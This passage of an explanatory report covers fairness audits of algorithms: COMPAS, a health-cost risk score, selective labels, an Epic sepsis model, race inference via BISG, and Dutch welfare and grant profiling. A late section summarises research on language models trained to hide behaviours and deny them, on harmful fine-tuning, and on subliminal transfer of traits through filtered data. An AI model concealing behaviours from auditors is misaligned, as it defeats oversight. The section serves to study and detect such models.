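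The two-year wait can also lead an auditor to overstate reoffending. ProPublica's criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so a defendant scored in October 2014 might already have a new arrest on file but could not yet have gone two years without one. Keeping the people with arrests and dropping the others inflates the reoffending rate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica made this mistake, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The arrest rates in the table are therefore too high, although the correction barely changes the false positive and false negative rates.

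*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) reanalyses the data by time to rearrest, counting each person only for the period their records cover. This matters because follow-up often ends before it is known whether a person would be rearrested. Of 2,362 white defendants with low scores, 409 had a new arrest. The other 1,953 returned to custody without a new offence or reached the end of the data.

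COMPAS remains in use, sometimes for other purposes. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) tests how well it predicts misconduct inside a New Mexico jail. The jail had a validation study from 2020, but detention policies and the mix of inmates had since changed. A good result there would be little evidence of how well COMPAS predicts crime after release.

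### Cost as a record of illness

American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one widely used product with data from a large academic hospital. They had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, the insurance data used to calculate the scores, and the patients' later costs and medical records. They also knew what the algorithm was designed to predict, which outside auditors rarely do. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished the analysis.

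The algorithm predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. An auditor with only scores and costs would probably have passed it. But the medical records showed that, at the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. For the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination reduced the care Black patients received.

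To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measures need by the number of chronic conditions, which is also imperfect because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. However, blood pressure and laboratory results showed the same pattern.

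The researchers then trained three algorithms in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome to predict.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
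| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group but found fewer of the most expensive patients. The manufacturer repeated the audit on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer hoped to include such a change in a later version, but no independent validation appears to have been published.

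### Outcomes known only for selected people

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that never occur. A welfare applicant whom nobody investigated was either eligible or not, and a caseworker could still find out, but a rejected loan applicant has no repayment record because the lender never made the loan.

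Consider a lender with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 400 |
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 360 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 400 | 600 |

The repayment rate among approved borrowers is 90% in both groups, but this does not establish that the lender treats the groups equally. The auditor wants the true positive rate, which is the share of applicants who would repay a loan and were approved for one, out of all those who would repay. This rate is 100% for both groups if the auditor calculates it from approved borrowers alone, because those records leave out everyone the lender rejected. To get a meaningful figure, the auditor also needs to know or estimate how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

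| Rejected applicants who would have repaid | True positive rate, group A | True positive rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 ÷ 540 = 100% | 360 ÷ 360 = 100% |
| Half in each group | 540 ÷ 740 = 73% | 360 ÷ 660 = 55% |
| Half in group A, one-fifth in group B | 540 ÷ 740 = 73% | 360 ÷ 480 = 75% |
| All | 540 ÷ 940 = 57% | 360 ÷ 960 = 38% |

The lender's records are consistent with every row. Without assumptions, the gap could be anywhere from 63 points against group B to 43 points in its favour, and more records of the same kind would not narrow that range.

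Auditors often fill in the missing outcomes by extrapolation. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes one such method, reject inference, in which a model learns from approved borrowers and predicts whether rejected applicants would have repaid. This is reasonable if approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded details would repay at the same rate. But if loan officers rejected people because of something they noticed in an interview and didn't record, the method will probably make the rejected applicants look too creditworthy. Auditors can't tell from the lender's records whether this happened. If the lender never approved anyone with, say, a very low income, the model also has little data for predicting whether such applicants would have repaid.

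Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that an auditor can sometimes reach a conclusion without filling in the missing outcomes. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in selection rates between two groups. In some cases they can construct an alternative algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. Such an alternative could be useful in American employment cases, where a practice may be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well.

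### Outcomes that depend on timing and treatment

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that can damage organs. Doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has it, so auditors have to infer cases and their timing from hospital records. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, developed a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

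The model's area under the curve was 0.63. This is the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without sepsis, and guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (2021). Much of the disagreement was about the outcome record. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discounted alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep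 Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed on the definition and timing of sepsis. Michigan's choice seems better for an early-warning tool, since an alert is of little use once the doctor has ordered treatment.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the new version was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

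The outcome record counted sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so it left out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that make a patient count as a sepsis case, and the alert would then look correct. Recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring, although the old version's alerts may already have affected the earlier rates. Conversely, if an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the record will show a false alarm.

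In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided both effects by running the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to clinicians. They compared the stored scores for 198,494 visits with three established definitions of sepsis. The last column uses alert levels chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms.

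| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | Area under the curve | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 0.94 and a critic 0.85 by using different definitions of a correct decision. An auditor should therefore choose the definition before seeing the results and state it in the report.

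### Better outcome records and their cost

The most direct remedy for selective labels is to collect outcomes for a random sample of people the system did not select. The lender in the example could approve 100 rejected applicants from each group at random. If half of each sample repaid, the auditor could estimate the true positive rate at roughly 69% to 77% for group A and 50% to 60% for group B, but the lender would have 100 bad loans. A welfare office could review a random sample of unflagged applications at lower cost, though the reviews would intrude on people nobody suspected. Courts could hardly use this method, because they would have to release defendants at random.

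When an outcome exists but is poorly recorded, experts can reassess a sample of records. Wong, Currey and colleagues describe manual review by physicians as the standard for judging automated sepsis labels. But at 15 minutes a record, reviewing 1,000 records would take 250 hours. If about 3% of visits involve sepsis, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 30 sepsis cases, and an estimate that the model catches 60% of them would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Reviewers can find more sepsis cases by concentrating on patients with high model scores, but they must also review some patients with low scores to find cases the model missed.

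Linking the system's outputs to records held elsewhere can provide outcomes for far more people. ProPublica did this with court records, and Obermeyer and colleagues did it with medical records. An auditor needs names or other identifiers to match the files, and permission to use them. Florida's open-records laws made this fairly easy for ProPublica. Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish their patients' records, so they released their code with a synthetic data set. Checking the findings on the real patients requires access to the hospital's data.

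## Measuring group differences when group membership is not recorded

A lender with records of every application, decision and repayment still can't compare Black and white applicants if it never recorded race. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data. Auditors can ask people directly, get counts from a statistics office, guess each person's group, or calculate how small or large the gap between groups could be given the available data.

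### Why the data are missing

The law sometimes forbids collecting data on group membership. American lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race for credit cards, car loans or student loans, though they do record it for mortgages. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, explain that this restriction was meant to stop lenders from discriminating on purpose. It also makes unintentional discrimination harder to find. France and many other European countries collect no racial statistics as a matter of policy, and EU data protection law restricts data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not on that list, so European auditors can usually compare men and women more easily than ethnic groups or disabled and non-disabled people.

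American health plans lack race data on most of their members because collecting it is expensive and people fear discrimination if they reveal their race, according to Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*.

Other organisations could collect the data but choose not to. Professional auditors writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describe clients who follow the principle of data minimisation, under which a company should hold no more personal data than it needs. Some had kept so little data that they could not check whether their model worked, let alone whether it was biased.

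### Asking people

The simplest way to learn people's group membership is to ask them. Some of the auditors' clients did this by contacting selected customers and explaining why they needed the information. A few hundred people from each group can be enough for a useful comparison. However, Dong and Wang warn that voluntary disclosure produces a biased sample, because some people have more reason than others to withhold the information.

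Suppose the lender from the earlier examples, which approves 30% of majority applicants and 24% of minority applicants, surveys all applicants after its decisions.

| Who answers | Majority approval rate | Minority approval rate | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30% | 24% | 6 points against the minority |
| 60% of approved and 30% of rejected applicants | 46% | 39% | 7 points against the minority |
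| The same, but only 20% of rejected minority applicants | 46% | 49% | 2 points in the minority's favour |

The lender knows its decision on every applicant, so it can correct the middle row by giving each rejected respondent twice the weight of an approved one. It can't correct the bottom row this way because it doesn't know how many of the rejected people who ignored the survey belonged to the minority. Weighting would still put the minority's approval rate at about 32%. An auditor who relies on a survey should report the response rate separately for approved and rejected applicants, and treat a low rate among the rejected as a serious weakness.

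### Linking to official statistics

In some countries, the national statistics office has records of where people and their parents were born. Dutch auditors used such records to examine how the student finance agency, DUO, checked grants for students living away from their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk profile that DUO used from 2012 to 2023 to look for students who were not entitled to the grant. The profile used three simple criteria, giving higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents' address. Staff then chose which of the scored students to investigate, often with a home visit.

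After journalists reported that students with a migration background were over-represented, the first investigators had no data on individual students' origins. The accounting firm PwC used migration statistics for whole postcodes and could not determine with certainty whether DUO had treated similar cases equally. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), the evidence at that stage was based on surnames and estimates.

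The statistics office then supplied better data, which Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias, analysed in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). DUO sent its records to the office, which returned the origins of more than 300,000 students as counts for 1,401 groups, such as all the students in one risk category. It gave figures only for groups of more than 10 people and rounded them to the nearest ten, so the auditors never learned any individual's origin.

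The main results cover the 248,650 students who received the grant in February 2014. They compare students of Dutch origin with students who have a non-European migration background, meaning that they or at least one parent were born outside Europe.

| Event | How much likelier for students with a non-European background |
|---|---|
| The profile rated the student high-risk | 2.0 times |
| Staff selected the student for a check | 6.2 times |
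| The student had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

The manual selection evidently added to the disparity. Even among students whom the profile had rated high-risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. The counts also show how the profile could disadvantage these students without using origin. Students with a non-European background made up 63% of those at the lowest vocational levels but 13% of those at research universities. The age criterion worked slightly in their favour, because they were older on average, but the other two criteria outweighed it.

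The evidence against the profile itself is less consistent than it appears from the headline figures. In the 2019 data, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely to be rated high-risk. Many of them had parents whose address DUO did not know, so the profile put them in an "unknown" category instead. Staff were still 3.6 times as likely to select them.

Algorithm Audit could not determine whether misuse was more common in one group. In the 2014 data, 86% of the 1,240 students whom DUO found to have misused the grant had a non-European background, but DUO had also checked that group far more often. A random sample of students could have shown whether misuse rates differed, but the existing one was too small. The statistics office also counts the grandchildren of migrants as Dutch, so the audit could not measure how DUO treated them.

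The government apologised in March 2024, before the new data arrived. The education minister then wrote that the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought". Holstege and colleagues report that the government announced €61 million in compensation.

Algorithm Audit also tested what it could have found without any data on origin. It ran a clustering algorithm that repeatedly splits students by education, age and distance from their parents to find clusters with unusually high or low shares of high-risk ratings. It found three, in which the profile had rated 3%, 21% and 53% of students high-risk. The last consisted entirely of students at the higher vocational levels, many of whom lived near their parents. An expert might have guessed that this pattern would affect ethnic minorities, but the clusters themselves don't show it. The algorithm also used the same three characteristics as the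 profile, so its clusters partly reproduced the profile's own rules. Holstege and colleagues reasonably present the method as a starting point for human experts.

### Guessing from names and addresses

When no one will supply the missing attribute, auditors often infer it from a proxy. The best-known American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which estimates a person's race from their surname and neighbourhood. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

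P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

P(race | surname) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(area | race) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area. Both come from census tables.

Take a woman whose surname belongs mostly to white people but who lives in an area with many Black residents. The figures are invented.

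| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with her surname | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Members of the group living in her area, per 100,000 nationally | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Product | 0.60 | 2.10 | 0.10 |
| Product ÷ total of 2.80 | 21% | 75% | 4% |

Based on her surname alone, she is probably white, but adding her address makes Black the most likely group. An auditor can then label her Black, or count her as 0.75 of a Black applicant, 0.21 of a white applicant and 0.04 of an applicant from another group. A variant of the method also multiplies by a term for her first name.

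The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. This is often false, for example because relatives with the same surname live near one another. The method is also useless for some attributes, such as disability, because a surname and an address are very little help in predicting them.

The U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau nevertheless used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers. Critics questioned whether guesses about race could support penalties of that size. More recently, Colorado regulators considered similar methods in draft rules for testing insurers, and New York regulators did so in a circular to insurers.

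### How wrong guesses distort the gap

Xin and colleagues checked the first-name version of the method against the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their own race. It classified 81% of them correctly. Of the people it labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black. But it labelled only 65% of the Black voters as Black and 32% as white.

Such errors mix the groups. Suppose the lender's applicants were all Black or white, in the same numbers as these voters and with the same errors. Its true approval rates are 30% for white applicants and 24% for Black applicants.

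- Of the people labelled Black, 77% are Black and 23% are white, so their approval rate is 0.77 × 24% + 0.23 × 30% = 25.4%.
- Of the people labelled white, 89% are white and 11% are Black, so their approval rate is 0.89 × 30% + 0.11 × 24% = 29.3%.

The auditor would measure a gap of 4 points instead of 6. This example assumes that the method's mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions. In practice they are often related, so auditors can't assume that the measured gap is a cautious estimate, as they could if mixing were the only problem.

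To test this, Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance prices for their postcode, age and sex. They then measured how much more each group paid per month than white voters did. The middle column shows the effect of mixing alone.

| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
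| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

Mixing should have reduced the gap for Black voters by about a third, but guessing race increased it by more than a quarter. The likely reason is that the method relies heavily on address. It tends to label Black people in mostly white areas as white, and white people in mostly Black areas as Black. The people it labels Black therefore live disproportionately in mostly Black areas, where insurance cost more. After adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was still larger with guessed race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

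This is a demanding test of the method because the prices in these data depend only on postcode, age and sex. The distortion would probably be smaller for decisions that depend less on address. Still, earlier comparisons using mortgage data also found that guessed race tended to exaggerate gaps, while other studies found the opposite. An auditor who has only guesses can't tell from the data whether they exaggerate or understate the gap.

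Kallus and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the proxy predicts either group membership or the outcome perfectly, the data are consistent with more than one value for the gap between groups, and collecting more of the same data will not help. Suppose 100 applicants share a surname and neighbourhood, 50 are Black and 50 are white, and the lender approved 50. It may have approved all the Black applicants and no white ones, or the reverse, or 25 of each. BISG can't distinguish these cases because it gives every applicant the same racial probabilities. Any single figure for the gap therefore depends on an assumption, usually that race makes no further difference to decisions among people with the same surname and neighbourhood. This assumption rules out some of the discrimination that an audit is meant to detect.

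### Computing bounds

An auditor who does not want to make that assumption can calculate the largest and smallest gaps that fit the data. Suppose a bank approves 20% of applicants from one occupation, and census data show that 90% of people in that occupation belong to group A. Out of 100 applicants, 20 are approved, 90 are in group A and 10 are in group B.

- If all 10 members of group B are approved, the other 10 approvals go to group A, and its approval rate is 10 ÷ 90 = 11.1%.
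- If no one in group B is approved, all 20 approvals go to group A, and its rate is 20 ÷ 90 = 22.2%.

In general, if a share s of applicants is approved and a share a belongs to group A, then

max(0, s + a − 1) ÷ a ≤ group A's approval rate ≤ min(s, a) ÷ a

The range for group A is fairly narrow, but group B's approval rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Data from one occupation therefore puts almost no limit on the gap. Adding a second occupation can narrow the bounds a great deal. Suppose it also has 100 applicants, the bank approves 80% of them, and only 10% belong to group A. Across both occupations, each group has 100 applicants. Group A has between 10 and 30 approvals, and group B has the rest of the 100 approvals, between 70 and 90. Group A's approval rate is then at least 40 points lower, however the approvals were split between the groups within each occupation. Bounds are most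 useful when the shared variable nearly separates the groups, as occupation does here.

Real proxies are often much weaker. Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, treating the applicants' known race as unknown and using county, income or both as the proxy. The ranges always included the true gap between one racial group and the rest, but they were wide and always included zero too. Surnames might have narrowed the ranges, but the data contained none.

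The researchers had more success with an algorithm that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Genetic markers in the patients' records were closely related to both race and the right dose. Using these markers as the proxy, they established that the algorithm was less likely to detect a need for a high dose in Asian patients than in others.

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, apply the same idea to a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity. A census table supplies the ethnic make-up of each occupation. If each of the three variables has only two values, there are eight combinations, such as high savings, manual work and minority ethnicity. The auditor needs the share of people in each. The bank's records and the census determine all but two of these shares. The researchers try 100 values for each of the two,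 which gives up to 10,000 possible populations, and calculate the bank's impact ratio and difference in selection rates for each population. The lowest and highest results are the bounds, and the average serves as a best estimate.

They tested this on 25,000 simulated scenarios, made by combining 1,000 random populations and models with 25 versions of the data. In 24 of those versions, the two data sources were slightly inconsistent.

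| | Impact ratio | Difference in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the bounds held the true value | 100% | 100% |
| Average width of the bounds | 1.83 | 57 points |
| Average error of the best estimate | −0.010 (±0.410) | −0.2 points (±15.1) |

Ramineni and colleagues conclude that the average is a reasonably accurate estimate in most cases. That seems too generous. The errors average close to zero because overestimates and underestimates cancel out, as expected when the populations are random. An auditor assessing a single bank can't rely on this cancellation, and an error of 15 points would be much larger than the 6-point gap in the lender example. The bounds are more trustworthy, but a range 57 points wide will seldom support a conclusion.

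Auditors can sometimes report a result under the four-fifths benchmark without knowing who belongs to which group. With census data on American incomes, for example, every possible impact ratio between men and women was below 0.8. To get that result, the researchers had to reduce the data to three yes-or-no variables. Each further variable doubles the number of combinations, so 20 variables would produce more than a million, and the method as it stands could not handle a realistic loan model. The census must also match the applicants. If 90% of the people in an occupation belong to group A but only 70% of loan applicants from that occupation do, the calculated range of impact ratios may be wrong.

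### Whether to collect sensitive data

Since each substitute has serious weaknesses, many auditors would prefer organisations to record protected attributes. The IAPP article argues that data minimisation is only one privacy principle, and that companies can't honour fairness and accountability without enough data to check them. An organisation can record an attribute without training its model on it. American credit law has an exception that lets lenders collect demographic data to test themselves. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, noted that few lenders use the exception and speculated that they fear encouraging claims of bias. She wanted enforcers to treat self-testing as a sign of good faith and a lack of testing as indifference.

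The main objection to recording group membership for an audit is that an employee could use the same data to discriminate. The people recorded have only the organisation's promise that this will not happen. Members of groups that have suffered discrimination have the most reason to doubt that promise, and an audit most needs their answers. Keeping the data away from the staff and systems that make decisions would reduce this risk, though it may not persuade people to take part.

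Recorded categories can also be wrong or too crude. Dong and Wang examine this problem for gender, which researchers often guess from a name or photograph. They argue that guessing is always illegitimate to some degree, because it overrides people's own account of who they are and usually allows only two answers. But they think it can still produce valid measurements, because discrimination against women often depends on how others perceive a person, and a guess may capture that perception well enough when an auditor reports only totals. Guessing can't show how a system treats transgender and nonbinary people, whom it is also most likely to misclassify. Dong and Wang would therefore allow it only when it helps to fight discrimination in a way that no other reasonable method can, and the auditor minimises the harm.

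Their condition seems sensible for race too, and it is a reason to ask people or use official records wherever possible. The Dutch arrangement avoids much of the risk of misuse, because DUO never had to build its own file of students' origins. But it only works where the government already keeps such records. In France, an auditor could perhaps obtain parents' countries of birth, which researchers there have used as a proxy for ethnicity, but not an official record of race.

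## What training data tell an auditor

An auditor can find that a system disadvantages a group without seeing its training data, but the data are useful for explaining why. They are also the most direct evidence on some questions about the developer's conduct, such as whether the developer had the right to use them.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients each year. Journalists, unlike some regulators, have no legal right to training data. Lighthouse Reports (2023), working with the magazine WIRED, sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam handed over a model file. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the city refused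 to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead. The charts' source code contained the real records, without names or postcodes. The city later confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident.

The model was trained on 12,707 past investigations, according to WIRED's article, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Only 52 of the people investigated were under 27, whereas a representative set would have included about 880. Age was by far the most important variable in the model, and younger people got higher scores. An auditor who could only query the model would have seen the higher scores, but not how few young people were in the training data. Even a simple fraud rate estimated from 52 people can have a margin of error of 14 percentage points, and the model combined age with 314 other variables.

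The way the city had chosen its past cases was another problem. According to the city's internal documents, about half the people in the training data had a fraud label, but random checks had found some kind of violation among only 21% of recipients. The city had combined random checks with anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. If tips uncovered more fraud than other methods and were more often about women, the model would learn to associate women with fraud even if men committed just as much. Braun and colleagues could not check whether anything like this had happened, because the records included neither the fraud labels nor the reason for each investigation. Without the labels, they also could not compare error rates between groups.

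About 20 of the variables concerned language, which can stand in for ethnicity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. An auditor can spot such proxies from a list of variables, but individual records can also reveal less obvious ones. In Rotterdam, caseworkers often judged that people who had not passed the Dutch language requirement were unlikely to find a job quickly. If the city had removed the language variables, these judgments would probably have kept some of that information in the model.

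The records also gave the journalists realistic inputs for testing the model. They scored every person twice, once as a man and once as a woman, with everything else unchanged. Being recorded as a woman raised the average score by almost 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The women in the data scored only 0.01 higher on average than the men, so other differences between the sexes had offset part of the effect. Parents' share of the high-risk group was 1.7 times their share of the data, but recording everyone as a parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the excess evidently came from other characteristics that parents tend to have.

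These tests used people from the city's training data, who were not a representative sample. The journalists therefore repeated the tests on synthetic records and got mostly similar results. Changing a person's recorded sex to female still raised the score, but the model flagged men in the synthetic data slightly more often than women. The evidence that being recorded as female raised a person's score is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model flagged women more often than men. Rotterdam, which had suspended the model in 2021, said it had reached similar conclusions about bias from its own tests.

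### How the labels were made

An auditor who has the labels still needs to know the rule behind them. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes the labels for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. A released prisoner counts as a reoffender if a court imposes a new prison sentence and the person enters prison to serve it within five years. Returning to prison is not enough, because the courts are slow and some people go back for crimes they committed before their first term. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into an algorithm and revised it until its labels matched those of justice department researchers.

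Singh and Castillo then trained new models and tested them on people released in 2019. For people released from 2015 to 2018, the training data included those who had already reoffended but left out everyone else, because five years had not yet passed since their release. By the paper's counts, reoffenders made up about 55% of the people in the training data and 29% of those in the test data. ProPublica's similar omission was a mistake because ProPublica was measuring how often people reoffended. Singh and Castillo left these people out deliberately, after finding that this improved accuracy, but an auditor who used their training data to estimate the reoffending rate would get nearly twice the rate in the test year.

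### Origin, lawful use and test cases

Auditors can answer some questions about training data only by examining the data. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training sets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. Casper and colleagues add that auditors may need training data to judge whether a developer complied with copyright law and to look for examples that someone planted to change a model's behaviour.

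An auditor can rarely tell from the data alone whether the developer used them lawfully. A photograph in a training set does not show whether the person in it consented, so the auditor also needs licences, consent forms and a record of where each part of the data came from.

An auditor can also check directly for contamination by searching the training data for the test cases, although paraphrased copies are harder to find than exact ones. Without the data, the auditor has to rely on indirect statistical tests.

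### Hidden behaviour in language models

A language model may behave badly only in situations that an auditor has not thought to test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an auditor without training data finds such behaviour. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, and trained them not to admit it. The auditor was an AI agent that questioned each model and then made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of the audits when the agent could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which used another AI to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools for inspecting the models' internals did less well. On the models hardest to audit, the best tools lost most of their advantage.

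Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured what training data add. Their AI auditor had to judge whether fine-tuning (further training) had made a language model harmful. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 1.4% of harmful cases with queries alone, 23.1% with the fine-tuning data alone, and 56.2% with the data, queries and several other tools. These percentages are fragile because each set of tools was used in only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% rate means a single false alarm. When the auditor had every tool except the ability to run code, it detected only 4.2%. The area under the curve, a steadier measure, was 0.56 with queries alone and 0.85 with the data alone.

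The data helped mainly by giving auditors ideas for what to ask the model. But fine-tuning sets are small, and an auditor could not read through the vast collection of text used to pretrain a language model.

Auditors who read the data can also miss what it teaches a model. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning or mentioned telltale words, then fine-tuned another copy of the model on the rest. That copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy fine-tuned on paraphrases from a model without the instruction. The effect was almost as large when the original sentences insulted dolphins. It was smaller for eagles, slight for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant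 for owls.

Researchers call this subliminal learning and disagree about how general it is. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new tasks tested and offers a way to detect it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to one common fine-tuning method, which trains a small set of added parameters. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training data came from and testing the model that generated them. An auditor who knew that a dolphin-loving model had written the paraphrases would have had a reason to test for the same preference in the model trained on them.

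Auditors who can train a model further may be able to do without its original training data. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five models with hidden behaviours and five controls. They could not distinguish the two kinds using ten prompting methods. They then trained 5% of each model's parameters on blatant examples of the behaviour, and the models that already had the behaviour learned it faster than the controls. The method requires the auditor to suspect a particular behaviour, and the researchers have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

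### Many models fit the same data

Training data do not determine how the finished system behaves, because a developer can usually fit many different models to the same data equally well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) therefore treats query access as the minimum an auditor should have.

Suppose a lender has records of 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two groups, and half of each group repaid. It considers two models. The job model approves everyone with a steady job, and the savings model approves everyone with savings.

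| | Job model, group A | Job model, group B | Savings model, group A | Savings model, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 40 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| Approved, did not repay | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Rejected, repaid | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Rejected, did not repay | 40 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 70% | 30% |

Both models classify 80% of the borrowers in each group correctly, so the lender has no reason to prefer either on accuracy. But the savings model's selection rates differ by 40 percentage points between the groups, and it rejects 20 of the 50 people in group B who repaid. The data are perfectly balanced in group size and repayment, and an auditor who saw only the data could not tell which model the lender had chosen.

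Unequal group sizes would not settle the question either. If the lender had 900 borrowers from group A in the same proportions and 100 from group B, both models would still be 80% accurate, and the job model would still have no gap.

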